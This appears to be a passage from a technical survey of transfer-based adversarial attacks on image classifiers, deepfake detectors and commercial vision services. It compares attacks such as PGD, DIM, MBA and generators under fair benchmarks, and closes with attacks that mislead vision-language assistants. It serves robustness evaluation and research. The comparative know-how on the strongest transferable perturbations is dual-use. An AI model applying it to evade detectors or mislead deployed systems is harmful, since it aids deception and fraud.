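PGD beat FGSM on every measure, including by 33 points on different models. This goes against the general claim that iterating hurts transfer, but it fits the argument that iterative attacks often transfer badly because their steps are too small. PGD's four steps of 4 levels added up to almost twice the budget here, so a pixel could reach its limit even if its gradient changed sign once. With only four steps, the attack may also have had little chance to overfit.

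PGD's 89.8% success rate is far above the rates in the 60-detector study, at a similar budget. One likely reason is that all five detectors were trained on the same dataset, FaceForensics++. Shared training data had a large effect in the 60-detector study. Serrano and colleagues' success rates also include errors the detectors make without any attack.

The results on the other dataset, Celeb-DF, are harder to interpret. The detectors are less accurate on its images, so clean errors matter more. According to the paper, only the test images change, not the detectors. PGD with full access to a detector should therefore still succeed almost every time, yet its success rate falls from 99.6% to 65.1%, and the paper doesn't explain why. These figures are therefore weak evidence about transfer between detectors with different training data.

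Serrano and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training protects a detector. The table shows the three attacks' average success when the surrogate was a different model.

| Adversarial examples in training | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD, from the detector's own architecture | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| PGD, from several architectures | 14.4% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, from several architectures | 6.2% | 57.0% |

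On FaceForensics++, retraining a detector on adversarial examples from several architectures protected it much better than retraining it on examples from its own architecture, which suggests that the perturbations differ considerably between architectures. The protection almost disappeared on Celeb-DF. The test used perturbations computed on the detectors before retraining, so even the 6.2% result is weak evidence of how a retrained detector would perform against an attacker who computes new perturbations on it.

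## When better transfer costs success on the surrogate

Some remedies involve a *trade-off*, meaning that at a fixed budget they raise transfer success but lower white-box success, which is success on the surrogate. The oldest example is replacing I-FGSM with FGSM. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, this lowers success on the surrogate by 50 points and raises average success on unseen models by 7 points. Later attacks gain much more on unseen models and lose much less on the surrogate, and some show no visible drop there.

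### Why the loss falls before the success rate does

Let $\delta_s$ be the perturbation within the budget that gives the surrogate its highest loss. By definition,

$$J_s(\delta) \le J_s(\delta_s) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ within the budget.}$$

Once an attack has found $\delta_s$, no other perturbation can raise the surrogate's loss further. Unless $\delta_s$ is also the best perturbation for unseen models, better transfer usually means a lower surrogate loss. The reduction may be tiny, since Mądry and colleagues found many very different perturbations with almost the same loss. Real attacks also tend to stop short of $\delta_s$, which leaves room to raise the loss on both the surrogate and an unseen model.

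Much of this tradeoff doesn't show up in the success rate on the surrogate. If an attack can push the loss well past the point where the surrogate errs, it can end with a much lower loss and still fool the surrogate.

The two-direction example shows when better transfer reduces success on the surrogate. Its losses were $s = a + 0.2b + 1.5b^2$ on the surrogate and $t = a$ on the unseen model, with a budget of $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$. Suppose the unseen model errs when $t$ reaches 0.9. The last three columns list the models each perturbation fools, depending on the loss at which the surrogate errs.

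| Perturbation | $s$ | $t$ | Surrogate errs at 1.0 | Surrogate errs at 1.2 | Surrogate errs at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1.08 | 0.98 | both | unseen only | unseen only |
| Compromise ($a = 0.92$, $b = 0.39$) | 1.23 | 0.92 | both | both | unseen only |
| Maximum of $s$ | 1.86 | 0.31 | surrogate only | surrogate only | surrogate only |

If the surrogate errs at a loss of 1.0, the single step fools both models, even though its surrogate loss is far below the maximum. At 1.2 the step fools only the unseen model, but an attacker who moves slightly towards the quirk can still fool both. At 1.5 the attacker has to choose which model to fool, because no perturbation that fools the unseen model can raise the surrogate loss above about 1.27.

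A smaller budget can create the same conflict. If the radius shrinks from 1 to 0.95, that highest loss drops from 1.27 to 1.10. If the surrogate errs only when its loss reaches 1.2, the attacker can still fool each model separately, but can no longer fool both with one perturbation.

Real images differ in how much the attack must change the loss to fool the surrogate, so success should drop first on images where the attack barely succeeds. The drop should therefore be easiest to see when the surrogate is hard to fool, when the attack must fool several surrogates at once or produce one particular label, or when the budget is small.

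### Untargeted attacks on one surrogate

An untargeted attack with a budget of 16 levels can fool an undefended network in many ways. The table gives paired results from the benchmark, with averages over the twelve other models calculated from the published rates.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | All twelve others |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 22% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 33% |
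| TIM | 97.8% | 57.9% | 34% |
| GAA | 95.5% | 84.6% | 64% |
| AITL | 94.5% | 87.2% | 66% |
| DeCoWA | 92.6% | 98.7% | 73% |
| L2T | 99.5% | 95.1% | 75% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90% |

GAA combines gradients from nearby points, AITL trains a network to choose the image transformations, and DeCoWA warps the image elastically before computing each gradient. Compared with MI-FGSM, DeCoWA fools its surrogate on 73 fewer of the 1,000 images, but its average success rate on unseen models is 40 percentage points higher. Like FGSM, it even fools VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50.

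L2T and OPS transfer better than DeCoWA and lose almost no success on the surrogate, so good transfer doesn't require a visible loss there. OPS may use far more gradients per step, which could help it find perturbations that work on both the surrogate and the target.

DeCoWA may lose success on the surrogate largely because it stops too soon. In the benchmark's targeted tests, it runs for 300 steps instead of ten and makes ResNet-50 give the chosen label for every image. Forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any error, so DeCoWA must be able to fool ResNet-50. Running the untargeted attack for longer would show whether it could recover the lost 7 points and keep its transfer.

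TIM lowers success on the surrogate by about two points and brings no gain on VGG-16, although it does bring gains against defences. Dong and colleagues anticipated the loss on the surrogate, and proposed giving larger shifts less weight so that the perturbation still fools the surrogate on the unshifted image. With shifts of up to three pixels in either direction along one line, the unshifted image gets a quarter of the total weight if the weights fall off linearly, compared with a seventh if they are equal.

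Changing the surrogate's gradient doesn't always visibly reduce success on the surrogate either. SGM and LinBP still fool ResNet-50 100% of the time, even though they deliberately follow an inaccurate gradient. BPA, which replaces the abrupt gradients of ReLU and pooling layers with smoother ones, drops to 96.2% on ResNet-50 but reaches 96.9% on VGG-16.

The low ResNet-50 figures of MTA, DSM, AGS, QAA and SETR are transfer results, because those attacks train surrogates of their own.

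Xie and colleagues tested DIM by adding random resizing to the same attack on four surrogates. Without momentum, resizing changed white-box success by no more than 0.2 points on three of them. On the fourth, Inception-ResNet-v2, white-box success fell from 97.9% to 95.8%, while average success on three other ordinary networks rose from 17.5% to 38.5%. Inception-ResNet-v2 was also the hardest of the four to fool. FGSM succeeded on it 39.6% of the time, compared with 50% to 75% on the others. A clear drop only on the most resistant surrogate is what we would expect from the threshold argument, though four networks are a small sample.

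Xie and colleagues also added resizing to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation instead of working within a fixed cap. White-box success stayed at or near 100% on all four surrogates, and transfer more than doubled. But without a cap, the attack can improve transfer by changing the image more, as the averaged attacks on deepfake detectors did. So this result isn't evidence that transfer can improve under a fixed cap without reducing success on the surrogate.

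### Several surrogates at once

The drop in success on the surrogate was clearer when Xie and colleagues attacked six networks together and held out a seventh for testing. They did this seven times, holding out a different network each time, and the table averages the results. Three of the seven networks were adversarially trained. "Ensemble" means the prediction from the six attacked networks' combined logits.

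| Attack | Ensemble (white-box) | Held-out network |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 96.7% | 25.1% |
| I-FGSM with resizing | 90.9% | 50.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 96.8% | 46.0% |
| MI-FGSM with resizing | 92.1% | 63.1% |

Momentum raises transfer success by 21 points without reducing white-box success. Resizing raises transfer success by 26 points but reduces white-box success by 6, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of fooling several networks at once.

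The attacker can adjust the trade-off through $p$, the probability of transforming the image at each step. As $p$ increased, success on the held-out networks rose and success on the white-box ensemble fell. The trade-off was most favorable for the first small increases, which raised transfer considerably and barely reduced success on the ensemble.

Part of this cost also came from running too few steps. When Xie and colleagues increased the steps from 15 to 31, resizing without momentum kept improving against both the ensemble and the held-out networks. Resizing with momentum also improved, except against held-out networks with adversarial training, where transfer stopped improving. Smaller steps also raised white-box success. An attack on randomly transformed images takes longer to converge, so a comparison at one fixed number of steps can make the trade-off look worse than it is.

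A lower white-box success rate doesn't necessarily come with better transfer. In the benchmark, CWA fools ResNet-50 87.1% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the plain average of the same four surrogates, and it also transfers worse to the unseen models.

### Choosing a layer

ILA has a different setting to adjust, the layer of the surrogate that it disturbs. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues compared 20 steps of MI-FGSM with 10 steps of MI-FGSM followed by 10 of ILA. They measured the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The figures for unseen networks are averages over the three networks other than the surrogate.

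| Surrogate | Its accuracy, MI-FGSM | Its accuracy, with ILA | Unseen networks, MI-FGSM | Unseen networks, with ILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.7% | 11.3% | 38.0% | 32.9% |
| SENet-18 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.4% | 4.0% | 34.7% | 28.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 1.5% | 1.4% | 42.2% | 32.4% |

ILA improved transfer from every surrogate. It weakened the attack on the surrogate itself when that was ResNet-18 or SENet-18, but not when it was DenseNet-121 or GoogLeNet, so the trade-off depends on the surrogate even when the method and number of steps are the same.

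The trade-off also depends on the layer ILA targets. For ResNet-18, layer 4 gave the best transfer, but layer 6 fooled ResNet-18 itself most often, cutting its accuracy to 2.3%. That is below the 5.7% left by 20 steps of MI-FGSM, which had evidently not found the strongest perturbation. An attacker who tuned ILA by its success on the surrogate would pick layer 6 and lose some transfer.

Huang and colleagues found a better way to choose the layer that still uses only the surrogate. They aimed ILA at one layer at a time and measured the ratio by which it enlarged the first attack's disturbance in each layer of the network. They then chose the latest target layer for which this ratio still peaked. This layer gave the best transfer for most pairs of networks and close to the best for the rest.

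They think the very last layers are good for attacking the surrogate because the path from there to its output is nearly linear, which makes the loss easy to optimise. The boundary that many networks share is probably less simple, so an attack that relies on this linearity transfers less well. To test this, they added three linear layers to the end of ResNet-18, with and without non-linear activations between them. As they expected, transfer fell less sharply in the late layers when the activations were present.

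### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack can sacrifice less loss, because it has to raise the chosen label's score above every other label's. The benchmark's targeted results again use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100% | 5.0% |
| SU | 100% | 6.2% |
| OPS | 84.4% | 19.7% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| L2T | 100% | 80.5% |

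Compared with Po+Trip, which Li designed to counter shrinking gradients, the logit attack scores 43 points lower on the surrogate and 18 points higher on VGG-16. L2T and CFM beat the logit attack on both networks, so the task doesn't force an attacker to accept the logit attack's low white-box success.

The logit attack's 57.2% is also hard to explain. Another label may stay ahead because the attack raises the target's score without regard to the other labels, but the Logit Margin attack, which uses the gap between the two leading labels, does no better, at 56.5%. The setup may be the cause instead. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zeng and colleagues measured 61.9% targeted success on VGG-16 for the logit attack, almost three times the benchmark's figure. Their version also used momentum, smoothing and random resizing. The benchmark's two figures may therefore not hold for the logit loss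 in general.

OPS fits the threshold argument better. Its success on the surrogate did not visibly drop when any wrong label counted, but it fails on almost 16% of the images there when it has to produce a chosen label. It also falls far behind L2T on VGG-16. OPS averages gradients over so many altered images that it may lose some of the detail needed to reach a specific label.

The targeted results for OPS on the defences look suspicious. The benchmark lists a 45.2% success rate for OPS on the adversarially trained model, while no other attack in the same comparison exceeds 0.2%. Counting any wrong label as a success, instead of only the chosen one, could produce a figure like that.

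There is less evidence on small budgets. Zeng and colleagues tested targeted attacks at 8 levels but compared their success only on unseen networks, so we can't tell how much success the attacks lost on the surrogate. The closest test is by Xie and colleagues, who followed the rules of a 2017 competition that drew each image batch's budget from 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels. They attacked eight networks together and tested the results on three of those networks and on three leading defences they had not attacked.

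| Attack | Three known networks | Three unseen defences | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 97.9% | 26.8% | 62.4% |
| I-FGSM with resizing | 93.2% | 43.0% | 68.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 97.1% | 35.7% | 66.4% |
| MI-FGSM with resizing | 94.5% | 51.4% | 73.0% |

Resizing again lowered success on the known networks and raised it on the unseen ones. The results pool all four budgets, so we can't tell whether success on the known networks fell more at 4 levels than at 16. Reporting the table separately for each budget would show this.

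### When the trade-off matters

A robustness tester has the model and wants to measure its worst-case performance. Every image on which the attack fails counts as evidence of robustness, so even a small loss of white-box success makes the model look more robust than it is. ResNet-50 would appear to resist 0.1% of the benchmark's attacks under MI-FGSM but 7.4% under DeCoWA, even though the network and budget are the same. A tester who uses both attacks can count an image as robust only if neither succeeds.

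Transferred attacks are still useful in such a test as a check on the white-box attack. A perturbation made on another model is one more point within the budget, so a good direct attack should do at least as well. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used this check on two classifiers that imitate parts of human vision. As expected, PGD on the classifiers themselves lowered their accuracy further than perturbations from a standard ResNet did. The opposite result would have suggested that the classifiers' gradients were misleading the direct attack and that their apparent robustness was false.

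Transfer success is the relevant figure for estimating the risk from an attacker without access to the model. White-box success on the surrogate matters little in that case, because the surrogate isn't the system under threat. *AdvFlow* (2020), which introduces a query-based attack, points out that transfer matters less to an attacker who can send queries, because they can compute new perturbations for each new target.

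Sometimes the target may be one of the attacker's surrogates. If $q$ is the probability of this, $W$ is white-box success and $T$ is transfer success, the expected success rate is

$$qW + (1-q)T.$$

In the ensemble averages above, adding resizing to MI-FGSM lowers $W$ from 96.8% to 92.1% and raises $T$ from 46.0% to 63.1%, so resizing is worthwhile as long as $q$ is below about 78%. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest always transforming the image if the target is entirely new, and otherwise choosing the $p$ that transfers best among those that keep white-box success above a set minimum, such as 90%.

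Weighing transfer against success on the surrogate requires figures for both. The transfer rate hides losses on the surrogate, and so does the targeted version in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), which counts only images that already produced the target label on the surrogate. The benchmark's logit attack produces the chosen label for 57.2% of images on the surrogate and only 22.8% on VGG-16, yet its targeted transfer rate to VGG-16 could be as high as 40%.

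## How the remedies fare under equal tests and on commercial systems

Papers that propose a remedy nearly always report better transfer than earlier attacks, but they often give the earlier ones fewer gradients or a weaker setup. Several teams have re-run published attacks to see how much of the improvement remains under equal conditions. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tests them against nine defences. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces TA-Bench, a benchmark with more than 30 methods and 25 models. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks and re-ran some of them. Wang and colleagues discuss the unfair comparisons they noticed while compiling their 2026 benchmark.

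### How comparisons go wrong

Wang and colleagues point out that several gradient-based attacks proposed after variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) fail to beat it. Their table lists 21 such attacks after it, and ten of them have lower averages. One of the ten, AI-FGTM, borrows its step sizes from the Adam optimiser and averages 31% on the twelve models other than the surrogate, compared with 49% for variance tuning.

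Comparing AI-FGTM with variance tuning isn't fair either, because variance tuning needs about 21 gradients per step and AI-FGTM needs one. MI-FGSM also needs one, so it is a better baseline. AI-FGTM still brings no improvement, but it is only two points below MI-FGSM's average of 33%, whereas it is 18 points below variance tuning.

Attackers in a comparison may also start with different resources. Suya and colleagues give the example of ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogates to choose the queries it sends to the target. Its developers compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could, by trying transferred images first and then running Square Attack only on the images that had failed.

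| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer from four surrogates | 100% | 117 |

A deployed classifier usually resizes and crops an image before classifying it, but Li and colleagues found that many studies skip this step. When they restored it, the success rate of I-FGSM perturbations generated on a ResNet-50 fell from 13.8% to 12.2%.

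Some studies also test adversarial images without first saving them as files. Steps of 1.6 levels leave fractional pixel values, which an ordinary PNG file can't store. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, so it probably matters little at a budget of 16 levels. JPG compression discards fine detail and could change the perturbation more. Wang and colleagues recommend saving every adversarial image in a standard format before testing it. They also warn that a popular software library has updated its ResNets with more robust weights, so "ResNet-50" may refer to different networks in different papers.

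### Equal numbers of copies

Attacks that average over altered copies of an image usually differ in how many copies they use. Zhao and colleagues ran five such attacks with the same number, five copies per step for 50 steps, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and no momentum. The three undefended unseen networks they tested were all convolutional, so the table compares those results with results on the three convolutional networks in the 2026 benchmark, where each attack used its own number of copies.

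| Attack | What it changes | 2026 benchmark | Equal copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | mixes in part of another image | 75% | 75% |
| VMI-FGSM | adds noise | 65% | 85% |
| DIM | resizes and pads | 65% | 89% |
| SIM | scales brightness | 62% | 80% |
| TIM | shifts | 48% | 85% |

The columns differ in networks and numbers of steps, so only the rankings can be compared between them. Admix drops from first to last, and DIM, the oldest of the five, ranks first. DIM and TIM also did best when Zhao and colleagues varied the number of copies from 1 to 20.

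TIM probably improved because Zhao and colleagues shifted the image itself, whereas the benchmark blurs a single gradient, an approximation that takes less computation. Li and colleagues also found that shifting the image works better than blurring the gradient.

The experiment also helps distinguish better perturbations from larger ones. Zhao and colleagues report a standard measure of image distortion that can be converted to an approximate root-mean-square change in brightness.

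| Attack | Approximate change (levels) | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 65% |
| DIM | 10.2 | 89% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.6 | 73% |

Resizing adds 24 points to transfer with almost no increase in perturbation size, so size can't explain its advantage over PGD. Momentum adds only eight points, and its perturbations are nearly 50% larger than PGD's. The momentum attack, MI-FGSM, also ran for ten steps instead of 50, because its transfer stopped improving by step ten and sometimes fell afterwards.

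### Equal numbers of gradients

Li and colleagues looked for the strongest simple attack before testing anything more elaborate. They used a budget of 8 levels and 100 steps of one level each. Each of ten networks served in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as unseen models. TA-Bench reports the unseen models' accuracy on the attacked images. Because those models classified all the clean images correctly, subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives the transfer success rate.

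The best combination added random noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used look-ahead momentum. It raised average transfer success from 8.4% for I-FGSM to 57.6%. Both attacks used one gradient per step, so extra computation can't explain the gain. I-FGSM didn't stop too early either, since it took more than twelve times as many steps as it needed to reach the perturbation budget.

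Adding more alterations didn't always help. Adding brightness scaling to this combination lowered its success by about one point, and adding Admix lowered it by nearly two. Li and colleagues suggest that the altered images may have differed too much from the surrogate's training data.

They then tested variance tuning and two other attacks that average many gradients per step, IR and TAIG. IR penalises interactions between pixels, and TAIG averages gradients along a path between two images. For each attack, they built a baseline that altered the image in the same way and averaged the same number of gradients, but left out the attack's special formula. Each baseline transferred better than its attack. Variance tuning's advantage over MI-FGSM therefore seems to come from averaging over noisy neighbours rather than from its variance correction term.

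#### Adding remedies to a strong attack

A remedy's improvement over plain I-FGSM may disappear when the attacker already uses better methods. The table shows transfer success from ResNet-50 to nine unseen networks, with each remedy added to I-FGSM alone and to the strong combination.

| Added remedy | With I-FGSM | With the strong combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 64% |
| SGM (favours skip connections) | 27% | 68% |
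| NAA (disrupts important features) | 30% | 62% |
| FIA (disrupts important features) | 32% | 62% |
| LGV (copies from extra training) | 25% | 68% |
| MBA (samples network weights) | 37% | 73% |
| DRA (fine-tunes the surrogate's gradients) | 51% | 49% |
| RFA (adversarially trained surrogate) | 53% | 57% |

SGM, LGV and MBA still improve the strong attack, but by 4 to 9 points instead of 13 to 24. The other four remedies make it worse. Some remedies may correct the same faults in the surrogate's gradient, so adding a second one would leave it less to correct.

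DRA is the best attack of its type in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with an average success rate of 86% on the twelve other models. Most surprisingly, it does worst of the four methods that retrain the surrogate when combined with the strong attack in TA-Bench. Wang and colleagues combine it with momentum alone and allow twice TA-Bench's perturbation budget. Running DRA with both attacks at both budgets would show which difference matters.

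The four researchers who built TA-Bench also invented MBA, so MBA's success there calls for some caution. However, they tuned every method's settings on separate images, and MBA also leads the ensemble attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a different team.

### Equal time and the choice of when to stop

Attacks given the same number of steps can take very different amounts of time. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks against a DenseNet-201, including MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing. After 100 steps, it was slightly behind SMI-FGSM, which uses a more elaborate way of stabilising the gradient. MIDI-FGSM was ahead when both ran for 30 minutes per batch of images because it was almost twice as fast. With enough steps, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, and it still took less time than Admix took for 40 steps.

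More time doesn't always help, however. Suya and colleagues also ran an untargeted momentum attack against an adversarially trained Inception v3. Transfer success peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept rising until the attack ended. This is the pattern that defines overfitting, except that they measured success rather than loss on the unseen model. Momentum therefore doesn't always prevent overfitting.

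By contrast, a targeted attack on the ordinary DenseNet-201 fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but transfer kept improving long afterwards. Stopping when the surrogates were fooled would have lost much of that transfer, while waiting for the surrogate loss to level off would have run the attack on the robust model far too long. Suya and colleagues could not offer a reliable stopping rule that uses only the surrogate.

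### Generators on unfamiliar architectures

Zhao and colleagues found that attacks using generators or modified surrogates transferred best in almost every test. GAPF, a generator that disrupts middle-layer features, fooled the three undefended networks more than 99% of the time. But the generators were trained using ResNet-152, while the iterative attacks used the smaller ResNet-50. The undefended networks also included no transformers.

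Li and colleagues removed both differences. They used ResNet-152 for every attack and tested each one on ten networks, including three traditional convolutional networks and four transformers. Their iterative attack was the strong combination described above.

| Attack | Traditional convolutional (3) | Transformers (4) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 55% | 6% | 22% |
| CDTP | 59% | 14% | 30% |
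| GAPF | 91% | 19% | 47% |
| Iterative combination | 93% | 54% | 69% |

GAPF nearly matches the iterative attack on the older networks, so a study restricted to them would not show the 35-point gap on transformers. The comparison is slightly unfair to TTP, which is trained to produce chosen labels but is scored here on causing any error.

The small budget probably isn't the generators' main problem. They usually train with a budget of 10 levels, close to the 8 in this test. Zhao and colleagues also retrained one generator, GAP, with budgets from 4 to 32 levels and found that training budgets of 8 to 16 worked best, even when the test budget differed.

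Results against defences are even less stable. CDTP fooled the purification network NRP on 3.9% of images in tests by Zhao and colleagues and on 70.8% in tests by Wang and colleagues. The attack and the defence have the same names in both, so the difference must come from the generator's training, the surrogate or the way each team ran the defence. One team's success rate against a defence is therefore poor evidence of whether a generator can defeat it.

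### Remedies that keep their rank

Random resizing and MBA have the best records. Resizing performed best when every method used the same number of copies, and it is part of the strongest combination in TA-Bench. MBA did well with both weak and strong attacks and in a benchmark by another team. SGM also helps consistently, though by less when the attack is already strong. The reported advantages of variance tuning, Admix, feature disruption and generators depend more on particular settings.

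Many of the high scores in the 2026 benchmark belong to newer attacks, such as OPS, MEF and BSR, which neither Zhao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested. It is therefore unclear how much of their lead would remain if all attacks used the same number of gradients. In TA-Bench, noise and geometric transformations worked well together without extra computation per step, which gives some reason for optimism about OPS.

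### Commercial vision services

In all these tests, the attacker's surrogate and the unseen models learned from the same or similar public images. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested Aliyun, Baidu Cloud, AWS Rekognition and Google Cloud Vision without knowing the services' training data or architecture. They used 200 original images for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces by gender. Combining different surrogates, training methods and nine attacks gave 180 settings and 36,000 adversarial images.

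Success is harder to define for commercial services than for ordinary classifiers, because the services return several labels from very large vocabularies, and these may not match the surrogate's labels. For a clean photograph of a baseball, AWS Rekognition returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. All three are reasonable, but a test that checked only the first label would count an error before any attack. Mao and colleagues adapted the usual measures to allow for this.

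On average, the attacks transferred poorly, although some combinations worked reliably. The table compares earlier laboratory findings with the results on the four services.

| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| Single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held only partly; every type of attack had some success |
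| A larger cap on each pixel greatly improves transfer | Held only partly; the perturbation's overall size mattered much more |
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Failed; a medium-depth network could beat shallower and deeper ones |
| VGG surrogates transfer best | Failed; no architecture was consistently best |
| A larger logit gap between the wrong label and the runner-up improves transfer | Failed in many cases; the gap in probability was a better guide |

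FGSM therefore kept its advantage over iterative attacks on commercial systems, and Mao and colleagues call it a dependable choice for object recognition. This fits the overfitting explanation, but part of the advantage may come from FGSM making larger perturbations, since several of the iterative attacks in the study search for the smallest perturbation that works. With the cap per pixel held fixed, perturbations with a larger $L_2$ norm transferred better, while a large change to a few pixels could transfer poorly.

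Mao and colleagues also report that perturbations with a large $L_2$ norm can transfer well even when the attacker uses no gradient. Some successful transfers may therefore come from ordinary damage to the image. Szegedy and colleagues checked for this in 2013 by testing random noise of the same strength.

The failure of simple surrogates does not directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, who measured simplicity by the variability of the surrogate's loss. Mao and colleagues instead counted layers and parameters, because measuring variability took too much computation for their networks. A deeper network can have a more stable loss if it is trained with stronger regularisation.

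The test for targeted attacks was also easier than most, because Mao and colleagues used whatever wrong label the surrogate gave an adversarial image as the target.

### Systems that describe images in words

Many commercial systems answer questions about images instead of choosing from a list of labels. These *vision-language models* often rely on an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers that can be compared with a similar list for text. According to Wang and colleagues, training that matches images with their captions gives different models similar representations, so attacks transfer between them more easily. One attack they describe, VLATTACK, alters the image and the text together and transfers to models that weren't used to create it. But their benchmark covers only image classifiers, so we can't use its success rates to predict how often an altered image would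 mislead a commercial assistant.

Success is even harder to define for free-text answers than for the labels from Google or Amazon. If an assistant describes a photo of a dog as "an animal on a lawn", the answer is vague but correct. Failing to mention the dog is an error, but it is much weaker evidence that the attacker controls the answer than describing an object the attacker chose. A useful test would report these outcomes separately, name the exact model version, and ask the same question about the clean image and a copy with random noise as strong as the adversarial perturbation.
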